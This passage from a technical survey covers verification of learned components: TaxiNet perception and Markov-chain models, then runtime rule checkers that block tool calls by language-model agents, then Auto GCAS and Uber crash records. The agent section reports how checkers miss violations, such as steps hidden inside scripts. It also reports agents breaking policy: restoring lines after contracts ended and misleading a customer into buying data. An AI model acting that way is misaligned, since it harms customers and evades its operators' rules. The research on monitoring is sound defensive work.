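| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
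|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Under the movement rules, an aircraft that is heading left and goes straight moves one position to the left. If it turns right, its heading becomes straight and its position stays the same. A turn away from a straight heading changes both the heading and the position by one category.

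Together, the table, the controller and the movement rules form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose the aircraft is far left and heading left. If TaxiNet reads it as centred and straight, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of this is

0.382 × 0.043 = 0.0164

or 1.64%. Every other combination of readings with a non-zero probability makes the controller turn right, which straightens the aircraft. The multiplication assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model small, and note that a table for each pair of position and heading would be more precise.

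The same arithmetic applies to an aircraft that starts in the centre, heading straight. On the first step, it correctly goes straight with probability 0.614, turns right with probability 0.266 and turns left with probability 0.121. After a wrong right turn, it is right of centre and heading right, and it then goes straight with probability 0.199. That takes it to the far right, where it goes straight again with probability 0.172. Multiplying 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172 gives a 0.91% chance of leaving the taxiway on the right within three steps. The corresponding path on the left adds less than 0.01%.

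PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that the team used, adds up the probabilities of all such paths over any chosen number of steps. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

These percentages are far too high to describe a real aircraft. In the model, one wrong turn immediately moves the aircraft from the centre to the next position and changes its heading category, which covers about 23 degrees. A real aircraft would turn gradually and take several more images on the way. The model is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting how often either would leave the taxiway.

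### A guard that takes another image

One such comparison concerns a runtime guard. The team chose rules about the activity of TaxiNet's neurons, though many of the monitors described earlier could also serve as guards. A tool called Prophecy extracted the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule, which combined eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of those images, and TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than one metre or five degrees on all 755.

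If an image matches any of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After *M* failed checks in a row, it aborts or enters a safe state; the published code sets *M* to 10. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. TaxiNet chose the correct position for 65.8% of the images that passed, compared with 62.4% of all images, and the correct heading for 76%, compared with 70%.

For the aircraft that is far left and heading left, the chance of leaving the taxiway on the next step falls to 0.315 × 0.045 = 1.42%. The second factor is slightly higher than before because the guard made left headings harder to recognise, but better recognition of position outweighs this. The guard has a larger effect over the three steps from the centre line, cutting the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.91% to 0.40%.

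When the aircraft is right of centre, the guard lowers the probability of a correct position from 0.658 to 0.628. Of the 407 images it discarded there, TaxiNet had put 353 in the right category. One likely reason is that the guard checks for an error in either estimate, so it may reject an image for its heading even though its position is correct. A position estimate can also be more than a metre off and still fall in the right category, which is 3.2 metres wide. This loss is not visible in the average accuracy, and it is not enough on its own to justify removing the guard.

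### When the readings are not independent

The calculation assumes that the 11,108 test images are independent and representative samples from a fixed distribution, and that images in use come from the same distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues state these assumptions and describe relaxing them as a challenging task for future research.

The guard's abort probability depends heavily on whether successive failures are independent. If they are, and each check has a 17.9% chance of failing, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The study puts the probability of an abort after the permitted number of repeats at around one in a million. But a camera on a slowly moving aircraft takes nearly the same picture twice, so one failed check is likely to be followed by another. If that happens 90% of the time, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179 × 0.9² =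 14.5%, and ten have a probability of about 7%. The system would then abort far more often, and taking another image would seldom help.

Repeated misreadings are more dangerous than frequent aborts, which are only a nuisance. The earlier calculation reached 0.91% by multiplying the probabilities of three separate mistakes, but a shadow across the taxiway that caused the first mistake might well cause the next two. In the worst case, every mistaken right turn would continue off the taxiway, and the probability of leaving it would be close to 27%. The confusion matrix cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it counts images individually and does not record their order.

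The model also applies the 82.1% pass rate to every state, although the check passed 95% of test images with a left heading and only 79% with a straight one. Using a separate rate for each state, as the paper suggests, would easily correct this. Correcting for the similarity between successive images would require recorded sequences and a model that accounts for earlier errors.

### How uncertain the probabilities are

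Even if the images are independent, 0.382 is an estimate from 152 misreadings among 398 images. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.33 to 0.43, and the interval for the heading error, 0.043, is about 0.035 to 0.052. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 1.2% to 2.2% for the chance of leaving the taxiway in that one step.

For longer runs, the team used a tool called FACT. It derives an algebraic formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown entries in the table, then finds the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The formula grows so quickly with the horizon that FACT could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. PRISM had handled 30 steps almost instantly, but it used single estimates and ignored their uncertainty.

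To analyse even four steps, the researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading a far-left aircraft as right of centre. Zero cases among 398 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. This error would be serious because, if TaxiNet correctly recognised the left heading but placed the aircraft on the right, the controller would go straight, off the taxiway. At a rate of 0.75%, the error would raise the one-step failure probability from 1.64% to about 2.4%. The researchers could complete only one comparison, over three steps and for the heading property. Including the unseen errors barely changed the intervals but raised the computing time from 6 seconds to 141.

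*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out a further problem with grouping continuous positions into categories. The far-left category covers everything from 4.8 to 8 metres. TaxiNet might output "centre" for 20% of images at 5 metres and 60% at 7.9 metres. A single figure for the whole category would then understate the danger where the aircraft is closest to the edge. Collecting more images would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

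Cleaveland and colleagues use logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to yes-or-no results, to estimate how the error rate changes within each category. Their method then gives the model checker an interval that should contain the true rate throughout the category. The model checker uses the worst rate in each interval, so the probability of safety it calculates is a lower limit. They proved that this limit holds with high probability. They tested the method on emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11, and found that their models were conservative but simpler ones were not.

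Other researchers keep the measurements continuous instead of sorting them into categories. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates conformal error bounds that vary with the machine's state, then works out which states the machine could reach. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned image generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned model, and one of its test cases is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with the network TinyTaxiNet. Results obtained with a learned model depend on how faithfully it reproduces real images, as did the competition proofs about generated pictures of cars.

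### Separate models for bright and dark images

The assumption of a fixed distribution was badly wrong for TaxiNet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet recognised the heading in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet read 621 dark images as centred and heading left, and only 499 as centred and straight. For bright images, the counts were 44 and 964.

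Watson and colleagues built a Markov chain for each lighting condition. They used a table for each pair of position and heading, so they did not need to assume that the two errors were independent. They calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each. In the calculations below, the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the remaining probability goes to the worst possible starting states.

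| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The combined model, similar to the one in the 2023 study, treats the lighting as changing at random at every step. Its failure probability of 30.7% is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator with separate results for bright and dark days could restrict the system to good light, but the combined figure gives no reason to do so.

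To join the stretches, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by the probability of failing from each starting state and the probabilities of the possible end states. In their two-state example, a stretch that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. A stretch that starts in state 2 fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over two consecutive stretches, the first starting in state 1, is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Once the summaries exist, combining them takes almost no time. Calculating all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, while a direct PRISM calculation for 64 bright stretches took 482 seconds.

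The method can also cover sequences whose order and length nobody knows beforehand. It needs a condition on the aircraft's likely states that is true before a stretch and true again afterwards if the aircraft has not failed, much like the loop invariant in the braking proof. If every stretch that starts under this condition fails with a probability of at most ε, then *k* stretches fail with a probability of at most

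1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches with ε = 0.01, the bound is 9.6% after ten stretches and 63% after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the team could prove the condition with ε = 0.306, which gives 97% after ten. A bound that high is nearly useless as a guarantee, and Watson and colleagues say that their error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are so simple. The bound is more informative when a condition is easy for the machine. In their other case study, a simulated race car with a laser scanner never failed on straight sections, so the bound was zero for any number of them.

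The separate models replace one assumption about the images with several narrower ones. Someone still has to list the conditions and collect images of each. Dusk or wet tarmac would need its own table, and gradually changing lighting does not fit neatly into any one table. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work.

### Checking the model in a new place

An airport that buys such a system may have different markings from the airport where Boeing took its pictures. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) ask how likely a model built in one environment is to still describe the system in another.

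The researchers begin with an interval for every entry in the table. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those intervals. In the new environment, they collect fresh readings and use Bayes' rule to calculate which error rates are now plausible. The share of those plausible rates that fall inside the original intervals measures how well the old model fits. The method therefore gives a minimum probability of success if the model is valid, and a degree of confidence that it is valid.

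The main test used a simulated agent that had to reach a target while receiving noisy estimates of the target's position. From ten starting points, the proved minimum probability of success ranged from 69% to 84%. In the matching environment, the agent succeeded in every recorded run, so the guarantee was true but very cautious. Confidence in the model was between 65% and 78% for four new sets of data from that environment. In ten environments where the estimates were strongly biased, success rates fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and confidence in the model was zero to four decimal places.

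The separation is clear, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases because they could not tell whether those lay inside or outside the model. An airport with slightly faded markings would probably be a harder case.

The theorem supports using the confidence figure for the state with the worst fit, but the 78% reported for the experiments is the median across states. The median was chosen because a state with few readings could lower the worst-case figure for no good reason. However, a median of 78% is compatible with a very poor fit in nearly half of the states, possibly including those where an aircraft is near the edge of a taxiway.

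The size of the categories can matter more than the data. In a separate test, Peper and colleagues halved the width of the squares that divided the same space, which raised the proved minimum from 3.6% to 99.98% without any change to the simulated system. With coarse squares, the model checker had to consider many movements that could never happen. Finer squares need more readings and computing time, and the team names scalability as the method's most obvious limitation.

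### Using the table while the aircraft moves

The confusion matrix can also help a supervisor interpret readings as they arrive. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be in the centre or left of it, and TaxiNet reports "centre". It does so for 84.2% of images from the centre but also for 62.7% of images from the left, so the probability that the aircraft is on the left falls only from 50% to 43%. If the aircraft keeps its position and the next reading is "left", that probability rises to 96%, because TaxiNet almost never reports "left" when the aircraft is in the centre. A controller that used only the latest reading would have assumed after the first one that the aircraft was in the centre.

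In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield on this principle. They calculate an interval for each entry in the table, and the shield tracks every set of probabilities for the aircraft's state that the intervals and past readings allow. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all of these sets. They tested the shields on four systems, including TaxiNet, and the shields improved safety compared with existing methods. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version relies on sampling and does not have the same guarantee.

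The analysis also clarifies which changes leave a table valid. If a new controller takes the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often than the old one did, this changes how often each row of the table is used but not the numbers in it, so the table remains valid. The same change would make a single error rate for all positions wrong, and might also invalidate an ordinary conformal bound. Fog changes the numbers themselves, and the intervals cover only changes small enough to fall within them.

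### Contracts for the worst case

All these calculations need probabilities. An alternative is to work out which readings the rest of the system can tolerate and require the network to stay within them. Researchers call this requirement a perception contract.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) divides the proof between components, as Dennis's team did for the search-and-rescue rover. In its traffic-light example, a model checker proves that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red", and a separate proof must show that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. The white paper proposes proving the second claim only for regions of images around known examples and using a runtime guard to trigger a safe action for any image outside them.

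For TaxiNet, the contract follows directly from the controller's rules. An aircraft that is far left and heading left must turn right, so TaxiNet may report left with a left or straight heading, or centre with a left heading. As long as every reading is in this permitted set, the aircraft is safe on that step, regardless of how often each reading occurs, whether successive images resemble each other or how the light changes. But by the earlier calculation, about 1.64% of readings would break the contract, and the proof doesn't cover what happens then, which is why Watson and colleagues prefer probabilities.

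In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) automatically derived contracts for a simulated electric car that uses the network LaneNet to stay in its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and angles into cells and, for each cell, fitted a straight-line relation between the true values and LaneNet's estimates, which corrects for any consistent bias. They then calculated how far an estimate could stray from that line before the controller might steer the car further off course. They used the program verifier CBMC to confirm that the controller's code was safe for every estimate within that limit.

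With the smallest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates met the contract in several parts of the lane, but almost none did near the centre when the car was pointing straight ahead. The contract required that the car's error never increase, which leaves no room for a wrong estimate when the error is already almost zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this relatively harmless, since the car is in the safest part of the lane. A contract that allowed small movements around the centre would be easier to meet, but they would have to prove that those movements could not build up.

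They also warn against reading the 90% as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions and conditions evenly, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the centre of the lane and may drive at dawn for only a few minutes a day. An estimate outside the limit may also be harmless, because the next one can correct it. Turning the share of broken contracts into a probability of leaving the lane would require the same information as the Markov chain: how often each situation occurs, what the car does after a bad estimate, and whether the next estimate is likely to be bad too.

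## Experiments with rule checkers for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools, for example to cancel a booking or send a file. A rule checker can supervise the language model, which is the learned component, by examining each call before it takes effect. This is easier in one respect than supervising a drone or an aircraft, because the checker can often look up the facts it needs in a database instead of estimating them from an image.

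### Checking a call before it runs

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checking cycle. When the agent proposes a call *t* in state *s*, the checker pauses the call and computes the state that would follow, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the rules permit *s*′, the call runs and *s*′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the checker blocks the call, the state stays at *s*, and the agent receives the reason for the refusal. Suppose an agent has spent $80 of a $100 budget and proposes a $30 purchase. The price is acceptable on its own, but it would bring the total to $110, so the checker blocks the call.

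If the first state is permitted and Δ correctly describes what each tool does, every later state is permitted too, by the same induction as in the Simplex proof. The fallback is to do nothing and let the agent try again, which is usually safe because most purchases can wait. But the language model that proposed the bad call then has to find a better one.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a shop that pays refunds only after verifying that it has received the returned item. After two lookups, the checker has recorded that the customer is authenticated, that order 4821 exists and that its return status is "not shipped". The agent then proposes a refund of 127. The order is real and the call has the right format, so a check of the call alone could permit the refund. The checker blocks it because the return status must be "received". The agent then asks for confirmation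 of the return instead.

Barke and Murali add that recorded facts can go out of date. An agent that checked somebody's calendar early in a conversation should check it again before booking a meeting. A record can also be wrong from the start. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel as order 4821, the checker will permit the refund.

### Turning a rule about order into a formula

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a checker that turns such rules into formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The rule "A only after B" becomes a condition on every event in the run: if the event is an A, at least one earlier event must be a B. In the refund example, the lookups are events *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the refund is *e*₃, so the condition on *e*₃ is

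refund(*e*₃) ⇒ (receipt(*e*₁) ∧ order(*e*₁) = order(*e*₃)) ∨ (receipt(*e*₂) ∧ order(*e*₂) = order(*e*₃))

where receipt(*e*) means that event *e* verified the receipt of a returned item. According to the log, *e*₃ is a refund and neither lookup verified a receipt. The left side is therefore true and the right side false, so the condition contradicts the log. The solver reports the contradiction and identifies *e*₃ as the event to block. If *e*₂ had verified a receipt for order 4822, the order numbers would differ and the refund would still be blocked.

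VIGIL treats anything missing from the log as something that did not happen, so the log has to be complete. A language model drafts the formal rules from written instructions, but only ordinary code and the solver decide whether a run complies.

### What a checker can enforce

Li and colleagues build on a result published in 2000 by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who showed that a checker can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a run and stop forbidden steps. A run violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, "no refund before receipt" is a safety property, but "a confirmation email follows every refund" is not, because the email could always come later. The practical reason for the limit, according to Huang (2026) in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, is that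 a checker can refuse calls but cannot make an action happen.

Engineers can sometimes rewrite a rule about the future as one about the past. In Huang's telecom example, the agent must never restore a line after a record shows that its contract has ended. For a finished run, this is equivalent to "restore a line only if no earlier record has shown an ended contract", which a checker can test when the agent proposes the restoration. The checker still tests only what the records show, not whether the contract has really ended. Huang's other example, "perform a diagnostic after every repair", can't be rewritten this way.

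*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles duties to take a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, by verifying the agent's plan first. The agent writes its plan as a set of states and permitted transitions, and a program verifier checks that every successful path includes the required step. The agent may still depart from the plan, so a checker also examines each call and looks for unfinished duties at the end.

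### Blocking forbidden changes to airline bookings

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested simple checkers on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without checkers, 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong and produced no error message.

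Checkers for four rules raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checkers handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one, because the checkers used the booking record instead of the customer's claims. The checkers needed only database lookups, with no extra language-model calls.

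The researchers also compared blocked calls with the benchmark's correct solutions, for the four rules and a fifth candidate.

| Rule about | Calls blocked | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Of the 320 blocks, 63 were wrong, and most of those came from the baggage rule. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement to the cancellation rule. Its record of correct blocks supports this, but the results of removing rules are less clear. Without the cancellation rule, the success rate fell by only 2 points, while without the passenger rule, which had made no mistakes, it rose by 4.

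An agent does not always recover after a checker correctly blocks its request. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Checkers did not help in a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden requests. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a programming error blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. With the stronger model gpt-5.2, the airline success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

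### Verifying a plan as well as each call

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared it with unsupervised agents and three other checkers, one of which used a second language model as a judge. The results below are for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed without a violation, no checker | Same, best other checker | Same, Soteria |
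|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model, while the unsupervised Opus agent had 62 across the three groups. He and colleagues used the same formulas to block calls and to count violations, which makes the absence of violations less surprising. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. This result shows that the checker enforced its formulas, but a faulty formula could have let a violation through uncounted.

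The completion rates are more informative, since the benchmarks define them separately. They suggest that a verified plan helps an agent find a permitted route after a refusal. However, in the third group the Opus agent completed 30.2% of tasks when it was free to break the rules and 18.6% with Soteria, so strict enforcement may have kept it from completing some tasks.

He and colleagues report that the checker adds negligible delay, but planning is expensive in conversations because the agent makes a new plan at each turn. The cost per airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus. For the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

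### Finding violations across several steps

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on recorded runs of agents that followed written instructions for office, operations and engineering work. People had labelled 72 of the runs as violations and 80 as harmless.

| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
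| Progent, which permits only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to one proposed call at a time | 34 | 12 |

The advantage over the last two is good evidence that a checker needs the history of a run when a rule depends on earlier steps. The test probably overstates how well all four checkers perform, because Li and colleagues left out runs whose labels were unclear. Some runs also came from a benchmark of tampered instructions, so the figures do not measure ordinary errors alone.

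VIGIL missed a violation when a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without an integrity check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the log. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event because the language model had turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes.

Processing took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which the language model spent 4.05 translating the rules and the solver took 0.27. An operator could avoid the translation time by storing the translated rules. In another 216 runs using published instructions from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were real violations. All these verdicts concern recorded or simulated actions, so they do not show whether an agent would have finished its task after one was blocked.

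More general rules can cause more false alarms. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules tested in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs, compared with 10% for VIGIL on its own test set.

### Rules that need a learned judgement

A checker can use a database to verify that an item has arrived, but to enforce a rule against sending personal data outside a company, it needs a classifier to recognise personal data. Checkers usually apply a threshold to each classifier score. Suppose an agent's request to an outside service draws on two messages that have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker treats both as not confidential. But if the two are independent, the probability that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59. If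 they are never confidential together, it is 0.70.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities until the final decision. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and redaction fails.

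- If all three are independent, the risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.
- In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and never when B is. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

A checker that blocks any risk of 30% or more would permit the transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second. The difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent redacts the same file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, there is a 1% chance that both attempts fail. But the tool may miss the same name both times, so the chance could still be 10%.

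An exact worst-case calculation must consider every combination of facts, and 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They proved that the approximate risk is never below the exact worst case, so the checker never permits an action whose worst-case risk is above the limit.

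This guarantee assumes that the input probabilities are correct or lie within stated ranges. Engineers can estimate a range by testing a tool. For example, 5 failures in 100 trials give an upper limit of about 10% with 95% confidence, provided the trials resemble real use. If the probability for file B should have been 0.5 instead of 0.2, the worst-case risk in the example would be 60%. The guarantee also assumes a correct description of how each command affects sensitive data, but agents often write new scripts that nobody can describe in advance. Even when both assumptions hold, a limit of 20% permits actions that could leak data up to one time in five.

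The main experiments used 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues excluded cases with more than 12 input facts and rules because they needed to compare results with the exact answer. The results for the shell commands with a 20% risk limit were as follows:

| Method | Actions over the limit that it blocked | Blocks that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
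| New approximation | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 71.6% | 98.6% |
| Assuming independence | 60.0% | 100% |

The new method took an average of 0.22 seconds for the shell commands, compared with 1.0 for Praline, and 0.30 seconds for the agent runs, compared with 7.2. On a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.3.

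These results show that the approximation is accurate and usually fast, but not that it prevents leaks. The researchers generated the classifier error ranges at random and counted an action as unsafe when its exact worst-case risk was over the limit, so some of the actions that the independence method "missed" might have been harmless.

Worst-case reasoning also becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The checker would block the transfer at any risk limit unless someone supplied reliable information about how the files are related.

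### Incomplete rules and harmful permitted steps

All these experiments measure compliance with rules as somebody wrote or translated them. Huang had two separately written programs check 20 rules on 456 recorded runs of a telecom agent, and their verdicts always agreed. But both programs used the same interpretation of the company's policy, so comparing them could reveal errors in the code but not in the interpretation.

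Written rules can still reveal failures that a benchmark misses. In 32 runs, the agent saw that a line's contract had ended. It restored the line anyway in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. Huang replayed the recorded calls through a checker, which rejected all 30 restorations. The replay stopped at each rejection, so it does not show what the agent would have done next.

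An agent can also cause harm without breaking a rule. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then replies, which satisfies a rule that mentions only reading and replying. A checker that forbids all other actions would block the leak, but it would not help when the harmful action is part of the agent's normal work. In one of Huang's runs, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold a one-gigabyte top-up for $2. The agent had checked the usage and the price, and the top-up was below the two-gigabyte maximum, so it broke none of the 19 rules that Huang counted, which excluded a formatting rule that almost every run broke. Huang then added a check that the agent had seen an exhausted allowance before selling more data, and found five sales that failed it.

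## Records from flight tests and public roads

Aircraft and cars in ordinary use meet hazards that nobody thought to include in a test, and investigators and regulators publish records of many of these encounters. The supervised part is a person in some records and learned software in others, which affects what we can conclude from each record.

### An automatic pull-up for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot, recovered the unconscious F-16 student in May 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to begin fielding F-16 collision avoidance system* reports that it uses digital terrain data and the aircraft's position to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the aircraft and pulls up. According to a description quoted by the aviation site Fighter Sweep, the system continuously compares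 the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile.

The rule has to start the recovery in time to avoid a crash, but not much earlier. If an aircraft in a dive would lose another 900 metres during the roll and pull-up, the recovery must begin at least 900 metres above the terrain. Starting it at 1,200 metres would be safer, but it would interrupt a pilot who was about to pull out at 1,000. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon distrust a system that kept taking over.

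Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Testers checked whether the aircraft could fly low without "nuisance fly-ups", meaning unwarranted activations, and recreated typical F-16 accidents to see whether the collision avoidance system prevented them. *Point Of Recovery*, in the US Air Force's Airman Magazine, reports that the whole test programme included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure.

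If those fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 560. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because there were many fly-ups per flight and the testers planned the dives.

The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots died in crashes into the sea or the ground that November and December, when installation had just begun. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system and the Air Force had confirmed three saves. The student pilot was the fourth pilot it saved (Kamlet, 2016, *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*).

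The saves are unusually good evidence because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the intervention. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive cannot pull up, but a pilot who is awake and disoriented might have recovered at the last moment, so counting that case as a save takes more judgement.

Auto GCAS could supervise a learned controller with the same rule, because neither the terrain map nor the aircraft's measured motion comes from the pilot. Its record would not transfer as easily, because trained pilots seldom dive at the ground, whereas a learned controller might do so often, or during manoeuvres that the 103 flights never included. Nesti and colleagues placed learned controllers under a safety monitor, but those controllers ran a pendulum and a ground rover, so the results don't show how well Auto GCAS would work with a learned controller flying an aircraft. They limited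 the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles, an approach they recommend when equations covering every unsafe situation are hard to write.

The rule is also simple because mountains are fixed and mapped. A car has to avoid people and other vehicles, which are not on any map, so its guard can hardly work without learned perception, as Bloomfield and Rushby note.

### The Uber crash, second by second

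On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The supervised part was experimental driving software, and the fallback was a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the development of such software as reliant on machine learning, but several of the decisions that mattered in the crash came from explicit rules.

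The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar first detected her. The table follows the investigators' timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
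| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked her until the crash but never predicted that she would cross. One reason was a rule that discarded an object's previous positions whenever its label changed, so each new label left her with no history of movement. If a label lasted, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only after tracking somebody continuously as a pedestrian.

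At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. After the second ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

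Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping would have taken almost 27 metres even with instant braking at 7 m/s², so the rule correctly classified the collision as unavoidable within its limits. However, braking immediately, with deceleration increasing at the permitted rate, would have lowered the impact speed to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later.

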